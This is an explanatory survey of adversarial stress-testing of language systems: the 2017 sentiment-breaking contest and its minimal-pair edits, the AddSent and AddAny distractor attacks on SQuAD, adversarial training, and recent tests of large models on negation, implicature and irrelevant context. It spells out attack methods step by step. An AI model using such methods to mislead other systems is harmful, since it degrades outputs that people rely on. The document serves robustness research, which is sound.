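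The following pair break rates are recalculated from the published tables. Each is the number of pairs that broke the system divided by the number of pairs.

| System | Utrecht (49 pairs) | Ohio State (99) | Melbourne (42) | VTeX (97) | All 287 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based CNN | 67.3% | 70.7% | 45.2% | 18.6% | 48.8% |
| Bag-of-n-grams | 73.5% | 76.8% | 40.5% | 13.4% | 49.5% |
| DCNN | 73.5% | 69.7% | 42.9% | 21.6% | 50.2% |
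| Strawman | 79.6% | 70.7% | 45.2% | 18.6% | 50.9% |
| RNTN | 73.5% | 68.7% | 54.8% | 22.7% | 51.9% |
| Sentence-based CNN | 79.6% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 14.4% | 57.1% |
| Average | 74.5% | 72.6% | 51.2% | 18.2% | 51.4% |

Ohio State's average works out to exactly the 72.6 percent that Mahler and colleagues reported. The correction doubles every figure, so the rankings do not change.

The results look worse when counted by pairs. Li and colleagues, working from the halved percentages, found it somewhat encouraging that each system could handle more than half of the breakers' examples. But about half of all the pairs broke each system, and for the two teams that wrote their pairs by hand, the share was nearly three quarters. The overall rate would have been higher without VTeX, which supplied a third of the pairs and rarely broke a system.

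The table also shows why the sentence-based CNN came last. Melbourne's program had been trained against that network, and 33 of its 42 pairs broke it, compared with 17 to 23 for the other systems. Of the other 245 pairs, 131 broke the sentence-based CNN, 127 broke Strawman, the next worst system, and 121 broke the phrase-based CNN, the best. With so few pairs, differences this small are weak evidence about which design is more robust. Mahler and colleagues ran no significance tests, partly because they did not know whether their examples were representative of the hard cases that occur naturally.

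### Systems that broke together

Ettinger and colleagues had hoped to learn which systems could handle which features of language, so they looked for pairs that broke some systems but not others. They found some, but most of the successful pairs broke several systems at once. Of Ohio State's 99 pairs, 72 broke more than half of the six systems.

This is surprising given how differently the systems work. Strawman ignores word order beyond two neighbouring words, whereas the RNTN builds up the meaning of a sentence along its grammatical tree. Li and colleagues had expected the RNTN and the DCNN to do better on edits that depend on grammatical structure, but neither did, and they could not explain why. One possibility is that these systems were all trained on much the same few thousand sentences, in which adding up the favourable and unfavourable words usually gives the right answer. Training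 on such data would do little to make a more elaborate network learn anything else.

Breakers didn't need to know much about a system to break it, and a pair written with one weakness in mind usually worked on systems of other designs. This disappointed anyone hoping to compare the designs.

### The organisers' lessons

Participation was the main difficulty. The sentiment task had two outside builder teams, and QA-SRL had none. Ettinger and colleagues thought the short timetable was hardest on builders, who had to run their systems and submit predictions twice. They also suspected that people were reluctant to submit work for others to break in public, and suggested letting builders enter anonymously. They also proposed adding a breaking round to an existing contest that already had participants.

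Ettinger and colleagues considered no longer requiring breakers to start from a supplied sentence, which would let breakers target a wider range of constructions. Ohio State's experience supports this change. Its team, Mahler and colleagues, had trouble finding 100 usable sentences in the pool, which they counted at 521, because many of their tricks needed a particular idiom or construction that appeared only once or twice. They asked for a larger pool, so that a breaker could write enough examples of each construction to measure it reliably. Ettinger and colleagues agreed that conclusions about a linguistic phenomenon need several pairs that target it.

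To deal with questionable labels, the organisers proposed having outsiders check any that a builder or another breaker disputed. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), the winning team, had warned in *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* that other people might not always share their judgments.

Ettinger and colleagues released the pairs, but nobody appears to have published the results of current language models on them. The nearest later test is *FLUKE* (2025), which measures how models respond to small edits of sentences from the same collection of film reviews. Large language models generally withstood the edits better than earlier pretrained models, although Claude 3.5 was an exception. Every model was still significantly vulnerable to negation, and adding a second evaluative word to a sentence that already expressed an opinion easily misled them. Those models are now several generations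 old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's systems would do on the 2017 pairs.

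## The kinds of sentences that fooled the sentiment systems

The Ohio State team sorted its 99 pairs by what a reader has to know to understand the edit. Some edits changed a sentence's grammar or the form of a word, some changed the sentence's literal meaning, and some changed what the reviewer implied. Others depended on facts about the world, such as the weight of a brick. Mahler and colleagues published examples of each kind and marked how many of the six systems misjudged each edited sentence.

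| Kind of edit | Original wording | Edited wording | Systems wrong on the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | "remarkably convincing" | "remarkably unconvincing" | 4 |
| Grammar | "has not quite brought it off" | "has quite brought it off" | 4 |
| Grammar | "made me laugh harder than any movie" | "made me laugh less than any movie" | 6 |
| Literal meaning | "too dumb to make the grade" | "dumb enough to make the grade" | 5 |
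| Literal meaning | "took every cliche" | "avoided every cliche" | 6 |
| Implied meaning | "I think it's a sweet film" | "I think it's a film" | 5 |
| Implied meaning | "The performances are uniformly superb" | "The marketing was uniformly superb" | 6 |
| World knowledge | "light as a feather" | "light as a brick" | 5 |
| World knowledge | "An inspiring story for teens and up" | "An inspiring story for racists" | 6 |

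Mahler and colleagues picked these examples because they worked especially well, so the table doesn't show how the four kinds compare. Over all 99 pairs, edits to implied meaning broke the systems most often and world-knowledge edits least often. That ranking depends partly on how the team classified the edits. For instance, they counted a change of film genre as a change of literal meaning, but acknowledged that it could also be classified as world knowledge.

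### Word forms and grammar

Morphology concerns the parts inside a word, such as the "un-" in "unconvincing", and syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences. Ohio State used both to add or remove negation. Besides using "unconvincing", the team changed "entertainment" to "anti-entertainment" in the phrase "great big ball of entertainment". Four systems labeled the result positive, or at least did not label it negative. A system that stores whole words learns nothing about "anti-entertainment" from seeing "entertainment". If the new word never occurred in its training data, it can only judge the sentence by the other words.

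Comparatives caused more errors. All six systems misclassified "School of Rock made me laugh less than any movie I've seen this year", which is harsh but contains the word "laugh". To detect the criticism, a system has to connect "less" to both the laughing and the films being compared. Li and colleagues, who built two of the six systems, found that their convolutional networks tended to miss a change from "more than" to "less than". The networks were also insensitive to tense, so they could miss what a reviewer suggests by writing that something "was" good.

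The Utrecht team rearranged a whole sentence while keeping most of its words. "Someone has to save us from Lawrence's onslaught of cinematic dross" became "Lawrence is someone who has saved us from an onslaught of cinematic dross". A reader can tell only from the syntax that Lawrence is responsible for the dross in the first sentence and saved us from it in the second.

### Literal meaning

Most of Ohio State's semantic edits, those based on literal meaning, used an operator, which is a word or phrase that changes the meaning of whatever it applies to. For example, a film "too dumb to make the grade" fails, while one "dumb enough to make the grade" succeeds. Both phrases contain "dumb", and five systems misjudged the second.

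The organisers singled out a similar pair that broke all six systems. The original review calls a film a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that is "a little too willing" to swoon in its own weird embrace. The edited version says "just willing enough", which makes the sentence a compliment. In the predictions that Ettinger and colleagues published, every system labelled both versions negative, presumably because both contain "bizarre" and "repulsive".

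Modal verbs such as "could" and "should" describe what is possible or desirable, so they can turn a compliment into a complaint. In the Utrecht set, "Pride and Prejudice is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" became "could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation", a counterfactual implying that it wasn't one. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil report that almost all the systems got the direct statement right but the counterfactual wrong. The verb "try" worked equally well for them, because a reviewer who says that a film tries to be funny usually means that it isn't. Ohio State also used "try", writing that two actresses "keep trying to" offset a film's distractions, and four systems got the sentence wrong.

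The Ohio State team also reversed the sentiment of a phrase by presenting it as other people's opinion and disagreeing with it. They put "Many have told me this is" before "an exceptional science fiction film" and "but I simply can't see why" after it. Five systems didn't label the resulting sentence negative.

The largest number of errors on Utrecht's pairs came from words that convey a judgment without being favourable or unfavourable in themselves. Apart from modals, these were mostly stance adverbs, which express the speaker's attitude, such as "hardly", "supposedly", "barely" and "finally". Most systems correctly classified a sentence as positive when it called *Munich* "more measured and classy" than Spielberg's action films. When the team changed the phrase to "hardly more measured and classy", only about half correctly classified it as negative. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil point out that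 "a little more" would describe the same difference without the reviewer's disappointment.

Some edits changed which qualities count as good. Ohio State rewrote a complaint about "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" to describe "a grimly compelling horror film". It left the rest of the sentence, about a miserable time with unpleasant people, unchanged, because misery is a fault in a romantic comedy but can be a merit in a horror film. Five systems got the new sentence wrong. However, the edit also replaced "excuse" with "compelling", so a system that got it right might have relied on that word and not on the change of genre.

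The Utrecht team made a smaller edit of this type. An actor's "smoldering, humorless intensity" was "unnerving" in the original and "hilarious" in the edited version, which the team counted as praise for the character. Four systems broke on this pair. The bag-of-n-grams system and the DCNN labeled both sentences positive, while the sentence-based CNN and the RNTN labeled both negative. A break count alone does not show that the systems made different mistakes.

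### Implied meaning

Pragmatics is the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Much of it goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating. They expect the speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give enough information, and Grice called these expectations maxims. When someone openly violates a maxim, listeners look for a reason, and the conclusion they draw is called an implicature.

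"I think it's a film" gives too little information for a review, so a reader infers that the reviewer had nothing better to say that was true. The sentence contains no negative words, and five of the six systems got it wrong. "The marketing was uniformly superb" fooled all six. It violates the maxim of relevance, since people don't read reviews to learn about the marketing.

Both teams also used concessions, in which a speaker grants one point and then stresses another. "It's harmless, sure, but it's also charmless" is negative because the stress falls on the second half. Utrecht paired it with "It's not harmless, sure, but it's also not charmless", and many systems had trouble with both sentences. Ohio State swapped the two halves of a sentence. The original ended with the complaint that the execution "never quite filled me with holiday cheer", and the edited version ended with the sentiments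 being "right on the money". A system that only counted single words would give both versions the same answer and so get one wrong. All six systems took some account of word order, but four still misjudged the edited version.

Utrecht also turned statements into questions. In a review, "Is this an exceptional science fiction film...?" expresses doubt, but many systems took it as praise. Others had difficulty with ellipsis, where the writer leaves out part of a sentence for the reader to supply. "More of the same..." is short for a weary "This is more of the same". The team added "please" and an exclamation mark to get "More of the same, please!", and many systems failed to recognise the enthusiasm.

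### Punctuation and grades

Scare quotes are quotation marks that show the writer doesn't mean the word inside them. Ohio State used them in two pairs, both of which broke all six systems. One pair changed "Russell is terrific as coach Herb Brooks" to "Russell is 'terrific' as coach Herb Brooks".

The Utrecht team took a sentence that called a film "ridiculous, confusing, vaguely noir-ish nonsense" and added the grade "A+". Every system failed to recognise the result as a recommendation. Every system also failed when the team put a hostile review in quotation marks and followed it with the retort "What do they know."

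Text cleaning may have caused these failures. Programs often strip punctuation and unusual characters from text before it reaches a classifier, and Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspected that this had happened to the "A+". If a program deletes quotation marks, the two sentences about Russell become identical. The classifier then has to give them the same answer, and any system that answers "positive" or "negative" will break. A user would still get the wrong answer, but repairing the text cleaning might be enough to fix these failures, whereas it would not help with "I think it's a film".

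### Facts about the world

Some edits left the grammar alone and changed a comparison. Ohio State took a sentence praising a film for the "creepy elegance" of a horror film by the Italian director Dario Argento, and replaced the Argento film with "a Jim Carrey comedy film". All six systems missed the insult. Utrecht replaced "Shakespearean" with "EL James-ian", after the author of *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and only a few systems missed that change.

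Mahler and colleagues had expected world knowledge to be a serious weakness and were surprised that edits requiring it were the least effective at fooling the systems. One possible explanation is that the systems relied on names. The Melbourne team noticed that their network treated the names of certain people and places as signs of praise or criticism. If a name occurs mostly in bad reviews, a system can get a sentence about that person right without knowing anything about them. This might help with sentences about directors and actors, though not with sentences about bricks.

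### What failed to break anything

Of the Ohio State pairs, 27 broke no more than half of the systems. These were all 12 pairs in which the edit left the sentiment the same, 8 that changed the meaning of a word or expression, and 7 that relied on world knowledge. Of the 87 pairs that reversed the sentiment, 72 (83 percent) broke at least four systems.

The gap between the two kinds of pair follows from how the contest defined a break. A small edit leaves most of the words in place, so a system that mainly adds up positive and negative words will tend to give both sentences the same label. This counts as a break only if the edit reversed the sentiment.

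Three of the four pairs that Mahler and colleagues list as breaking no system were of this type. In one, "This is one of the worst movies of the year" became "This is not one of the worst movies of the year", and the team labelled both negative. A system that ignored "not" and reacted to "worst" would match both labels, while a system that had learned that "not" reverses a judgment would label the second sentence positive, which the contest would have counted as a break. The team concluded that it should have left such pairs out, because nobody could tell whether the systems had interpreted the sentences correctly or had merely detected a negative word.

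In another pair, "Big on slogans, but low on personality" became "Low on personality, but big on slogans". Reordering had worked in the sentence about holiday cheer, where the second half determined the sentiment. Here both versions are negative, so ignoring the order did not hurt a system's predictions.

A same-sentiment pair can break a system only if the new words mislead it. Utrecht changed "moments of staggering emotional power" to "moments of staggering emotional pain", which can still be praise for a drama. The change broke Strawman and the bag-of-n-grams system, the two that relied most directly on short runs of words. Three of the other four systems got both sentences right, and the RNTN got both wrong. This is one of the few published pairs that separated the designs as one would expect.

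### Could the systems handle negation?

The Melbourne and Ohio State teams seem to disagree about how well the systems handled negation. Li and colleagues call their convolutional network "relatively robust" to adding or removing "not" and to prefixes such as "un-". They credit the short word patterns it learns, and say this also explains how well the bag-of-n-grams system did. But Mahler and colleagues list three negation edits that each fooled four of the six systems.

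Both may be right. The marks in the Ohio State paper count the systems fooled but don't name them, so the two systems that understood "unconvincing" could have been Melbourne's. The word "relatively" also matters, because Ohio State's published negation edits fooled four systems each, while its edit from "harder than" to "less than" fooled all six, which fits Melbourne's view that comparatives are harder. But Li and colleagues don't report how many negation pairs their network got right, and Ohio State's pairs as a whole broke each of Melbourne's networks at least 70 percent of the time.

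There were too few pairs to settle the question. If eight pairs tested negation and a system broke on four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true break rate would run from about 16 to 84 percent. With 25 pairs, roughly a quarter of Ohio State's set, and 12 breaks, it would still run from about 28 to 69 percent. The two scare-quote pairs are even weaker evidence. A system that breaks on only 16 percent of all such pairs would break on both about one time in forty.

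Testing the same pairs on six systems does not give six times the evidence, because one peculiar sentence can fool all of them. Mahler and colleagues gave this as another reason for not running significance tests. The pairs also differed in more than the construction they were meant to test. "Not quite" is a common phrase that a system may have learned whole, while "anti-entertainment" is a word it had probably never seen, so an average over the two would be hard to interpret. A better test would apply the same set of negations to many sentences.

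### Breaking the question-answering system

The University of Massachusetts Amherst team attacked the contest's other task, in which a system reads a sentence and marks the words that answer a question about one of its verbs. Anderson, Blodgett and colleagues (2017) write in the team's submission notes that they added "neither/nor" constructions and extra items joined by "and", changed prepositions and word order, and used words in different senses. They also added dates and times, put more words between related parts of the sentence, and wrote sentences in which the system had to work out what a pronoun referred to.

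These edits exploit a different weakness. A sentiment system classifies the whole sentence, but a question-answering system selects part of it as the answer, and many of the edits add more candidates. For example, if an edit adds a second date to a sentence, a question about when something happened has two plausible answers.

Distance might matter because the organisers' classifier considered only words within two steps of the verb in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. If an edit moved the right answer three steps away, the classifier could not have chosen it, however well it was trained. Without published scores, though, it is unclear which of the strategies worked.

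### The same phenomena in current models

Researchers tested large language models on negation, implicature and sarcasm in 2025 and 2026, but none of the tests below includes the strongest models of December 2026. The tests use different texts and tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2017 break rates.

Negation still causes many errors when it changes which answer is right. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions in a plain form and a negated form, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is correct. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer under negation for 52 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in the plain form, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for about 40 percent. When the models changed their answers, they nearly always gave something of the right type,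 such as another city.

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence of how these models would handle "has not quite brought it off". But Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. They examined the internals of four smaller models and traced the repetition to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer and promotes an alternative, but fails when the suppression is too weak. The 2017 systems had a similar problem, because one small word had to outweigh much stronger cues elsewhere in the sentence.

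Results on implicature depend on where the sentences come from. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from what someone had said. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at inferring "not all" from "some" and at recognising causes that newspaper articles left unstated. But models struggled to do better than chance on 50 examples from real conversations. In one example, "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speaker plays golf near home.

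The models often identified the right implicature even when the researchers hid the conversation from them, so they must have been choosing the conclusion that was likely in general. Similarly, a 2017 system could be right about "not one of the worst movies" because of the word "worst".

Current models also make the opposite error from the 2017 systems, often reading too much into a remark. For *DRInQ* (2026), Arai and Ren wrote different situations around the same question and asked what the speaker meant. When a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window "Don't you feel cold?", the right answer is a request to close the window. On 400 difficult items with five choices each, OpenAI's o3 scored 67 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65 percent and GPT-5 62 percent, against 88 percent for people. In one item, an older sibling offered to carry some shopping. People took this as an offer of help,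 but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The gap is partly due to selection, since the difficult items included many on which people had rejected GPT-4o's proposed interpretation.

Results also depend on the question format. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more time to reason, it gave the implied reading more often in yes-or-no questions but less often when it had three options. Much of the increase on yes-or-no questions came from a greater tendency to answer "yes".

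The figures for sarcasm come from older models. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025), GPT-4o did worse than people on ironic remarks but reached their level when the prompt included a summary of Grice's theory. So the model could make the inference, but it didn't do so reliably without the summary. *CFMS* (2026) reports accuracies between 72 and 79 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Chinese and English sarcasm.

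No system should be expected to reach 100 percent, because people disagree about what is sarcastic. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) lists earlier studies of English in which the annotators' kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when annotators agree completely. The 0.81 figure covers only examples about which the annotators felt confident.

No direct test of how recent models handle "could have been" has turned up. The nearest is *CoRE* (2025), which asked models whether a described outcome was true in a given story. GPT-4o had an F1 of about 0.8 when the right answer was "true" or "false", and 0.46 when it was "unsure". No one appears to have measured how recent models handle reviews that end with an "A+" or say a film is as light as a brick.

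## Distractor sentences in the SQuAD reading test

The Amherst team tried to mislead a question-answering system by giving it a second plausible answer, but the attempt produced no scores. Two months after the contest's breaking round, a Stanford study tested the same idea on a much larger scale. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one misleading sentence to each passage of the reading test SQuAD and ran sixteen published systems on the altered passages. The systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A program wrote the first draft of each sentence, and people only corrected it.

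### Matching words instead of reading

To create SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid online workers to write up to five questions about each Wikipedia paragraph and highlight each answer as a span, an unbroken run of words. They wanted questions in the workers' own words, so they disabled copying and pasting. The words a question shared with the paragraph were still a good clue to the answer. A simple classifier that used them, along with some grammatical features, chose the sentence containing the answer 79.3 percent of the time.

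Suppose the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The passage says that in January 1880 two of Tesla's uncles raised the money for him to leave Gospić for Prague. A program that just looks for a place name near "Tesla" and "1880" has a fair chance of returning "Prague". Training does little to prevent this, because passages rarely contain another sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

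Jia and Liang called this weakness over-stability, meaning that the system can't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. For instance, it treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if it were about Tesla in 1880. Image classifiers have the opposite weakness, over-sensitivity, in which a change that makes no difference to a person alters the output. Most of the successful pairs in the 2017 contest exploited over-stability, such as one in which the systems gave the same label to "took every cliche" and "avoided every cliche".

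Jia and Liang consider the system over-stable because it does not distinguish the added sentence about Tadakatsu from one that would answer the question. The term can be confusing, because the added sentence changes the system's answer while the right answer stays the same, which looks like over-sensitivity.

They also had a practical reason for adding sentences. The closest equivalent of an image attack would be to paraphrase the passage, but programs could not paraphrase reliably in 2017. An added sentence doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an existing one, as long as it doesn't supply another correct answer.

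### How AddSent writes a distractor

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, produces a distractor sentence from the question. Their example is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of relations between words, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the closest word in GloVe, a collection of word representations in which words used in similar contexts lie near each other, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". If it finds nothing to change, it leaves the passage alone.
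2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had defined 26 types and chosen one fake answer for each. A person's name always becomes "Jeff Dean", for example. The real answer here is a proper noun that the program can't classify further, so the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammatical rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
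4. Five workers on Mechanical Turk each correct the statement independently. Three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.
5. The program adds each surviving version to the end of the passage, runs the system on all of them, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Jia and Liang put the distractor sentence at the end of the paragraph because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic, and a sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

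Contest breakers had to think of a weakness for each pair. AddSent's designers had to think about weaknesses only once, when they wrote the rules, and the crowdworkers didn't need to know anything about the systems. Language models can now draft distractors too. For *Power in Numbers* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote five distractors for each SQuAD question after seeing a few handmade examples.

### Three variants

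AddSent needs the system's answers on at most five versions of a passage. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it doesn't use the system.

AddAny ignores grammar and searches for any ten words that cause a wrong answer. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions in random order, trying 20 random common words and every word of the question at each one and keeping whichever lowers the expected F1 most. For a ten-word question, one pass takes about 300 queries. The search makes up to six passes, adding four more starting points after the third. It also needs the probability that the system assigns to each possible answer, because most word changes don't affect the final answer and so wouldn't show which words to keep.

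AddCommon works in the same way but can't draw on the question, so it uses only the 1,000 most frequent English words.

| Method | What it adds | Access to the system | Human work on each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Its answers, a few times | Correcting and checking |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | None | Correcting and checking |
| AddAny | Ten words, including question words | Its probabilities, up to thousands of times | None |
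| AddCommon | Ten common words | Its probabilities, up to thousands of times | None |

### The results

Jia and Liang developed the methods on four systems: Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single network and as an ensemble of several networks. They used 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development data and had people answer some of the same sets. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble | Average of the four | People |
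|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.7 | – |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | 46.1 | – |

Twelve more systems, which Jia and Liang had not used while designing the attack, did little better on AddSent. The single-model version of Mnemonic Reader scored highest of all sixteen, with 46.6, though it had come only seventh on the original passages.

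People lost 13 points on AddSent, even though the added sentences are not supposed to mislead them. Much of the loss comes from taking the worst result of up to five versions of each question. Three workers voted on each version, and if such a group makes a careless mistake 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five groups does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. When people got a question wrong that they had answered correctly in its original form, they chose words from the distractor 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 96.6 percent for the four main systems.

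AddOneSent compares people and systems more fairly because it involves no selection. People lost 3.4 points on it, and the sixteen systems lost an average of 28.8.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one could be taken as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

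The pattern of errors supports the idea that the systems were matching words. The BiDAF ensemble answered correctly despite the distractor more often when the original passage repeated part of the question exactly. A four-word sequence from the question appeared in the passage in 41.5 percent of its successes but only 21.0 percent of its failures. It also did better on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, so a distractor based on a short question has few words in common with it.

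AddCommon fits this explanation less well. Its strings don't deliberately include words from the question and have no meaning that could resemble an answer, yet they lowered the four systems' scores by almost 30 points. That looks more like over-sensitivity. A search with thousands of attempts can probably find oddities of a particular network that have little to do with reading.

The transfer results also show that grammatical distractors exploited a weakness the systems shared, as the contest's handwritten pairs had, while much of AddAny's extra damage was specific to one system. Sentences that AddSent had selected against BiDAF lowered Match-LSTM's score to 32.7, further than random approved sentences did (39.0) and almost as far as sentences selected against Match-LSTM itself (27.3). Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on strings that AddAny had found against BiDAF, compared with 7.6 on strings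 found against Match-LSTM.

### Training on distractors

Systems might fail on distractors because their training data contains none, so Jia and Liang tried adding some. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set, leaving out the crowdworkers because of the cost, and trained BiDAF on the original and altered passages together. Its F1 rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on AddSent and fell by less than a point on ordinary SQuAD.

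They then made two superficial changes to the test, moving the distractor to the start of the passage and replacing the fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained system scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original system, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, replied that the problem was the uniformity of the training examples. Their version, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place and picks the fake answer at random from SQuAD answers of the same type. They tested it on a stronger system, which ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard at the time. Altered passages made up 20 percent of the training data.

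| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the start | Distractor at a random place | At the start, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Most of the failure came from the distractor's position. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the AddSent-trained system's score by 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another five. A system trained with the distractor always at the start showed the reverse pattern, scoring 79.8 on tests with the distractor at the start and 60.2 on tests with it at the end.

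After varied training, the system still scored about six points lower on passages with a distractor than on ordinary ones. Wang and Bansal suspected that it couldn't recognise opposites, because words like "domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts and so have similar representations in the network. They marked each word in the question and passage to show whether the other text contained a synonym or antonym of it. With varied training, this raised the AddSent score to 78.9 and restored the ordinary score to 84.5. Without distractors in the training data, the markers raised the AddSent score by only two points, presumably because a system rarely needs them to answer ordinary SQuAD questions.

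By then, 64 percent of the remaining errors were on questions that the system also got wrong in the original passages, so the distractor did not cause them. But all of these tests build the distractor by altering the question in the same way. The improvement shows that a system can learn to detect a changed name or a word replaced by its opposite, wherever it appears, but not that it can learn to judge whether any given sentence answers the question.

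### Later scores on the same test

Some later systems improved without being trained on distractors. *QANet* (2018) matched Mnemonic Reader on the adversarial test, perhaps because its training data included noisy paraphrases made by translating passages into another language and back. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about five F1 points for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from making small harmful changes to its word representations during training.

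*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports the latest score, for ELECTRA-base, a small model with 110 million parameters. After training partly on adversarial passages, the model gave exactly the right answer to 89.9 percent of AddSent questions and 90.7 percent of ordinary ones. So a system can learn to withstand this type of distractor almost completely. No AddSent score was found for a current large language model.

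### Irrelevant text and current models

A few recent reading tests closely resemble AddSent. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding four fake paragraphs with an alternative chain of facts lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0.

A distractor's resemblance to the question still matters. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written for the question. On the MuSiQue question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 with no added text, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with the distractor. The effect varied between models and tests. On another set, MultihopRAG, the same kind of distractor lowered Gemini's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but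 that of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, only from 77.0 to 72.4.

Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a fall of up to 80 percent, overstates the typical damage. It comes from a small model whose eleven scores they averaged with a harmonic mean. One very low score can pull down a harmonic mean sharply, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the fall is about 45 percent.

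They also found that accuracy with distractors present declined as models reasoned for longer. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the decline, since a model might reason longer on problems it was already more likely to get wrong.

Much of the other recent work adds irrelevant statements to school mathematics problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which others, so they could add one to fifteen irrelevant quantities and check every line of a solution automatically. On problems needing five steps, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43 to 19 percent for Grok-3-Beta and from 26 to 2 percent for GPT-4.1. The accuracy of final answers fell less. As with SQuAD, training helped, and models trained on heavily distracting problems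 also did better on unfamiliar ones. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20 percent of their accuracy on Bengali school problems when two distractors were added.

Writing a truly irrelevant sentence is harder than it seems. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o altered mathematics problems until DeepSeek V3 got them wrong. About 20 percent of the successful alterations also led the stronger DeepSeek R1 to a wrong answer. People checked those and found that only 60 percent kept the original problem's meaning.

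Rajeev and colleagues then chose three general sentences to append to any problem. Together they tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, but the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences caused an error, so it has the same bias as AddSent's choice of the worst version. Rajeev and colleagues also write in their abstract that a remark about cats sleeping most of their lives more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in their results it did not increase R1's error rate (a factor of 1.0). The most effective sentence for R1 was "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", which is a misleading hint rather than an irrelevant remark.

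The same concern applies to GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 test in which adding a clause meant to be irrelevant lowered accuracy on school math problems by up to 65 percent. The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM Symbolic* describes a 2026 retest that scored GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 before and after removing clauses that were not truly irrelevant.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied where in a model irrelevant clauses cause errors. One of their problems asks how much Janet earns by selling the eggs left over after breakfast and baking, so a clause saying that five of the eggs were brown would be irrelevant. They found that Llama-3.3-70B first removes details such as names, then plans which operations to perform, then fills in the numbers and computes the result. By copying internal states from one run of the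 model to another, they traced the failures to the planning stage. There, a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, passed on information from the irrelevant clause. Changing the strength of some of these heads corrected 51 percent of the failures without retraining.

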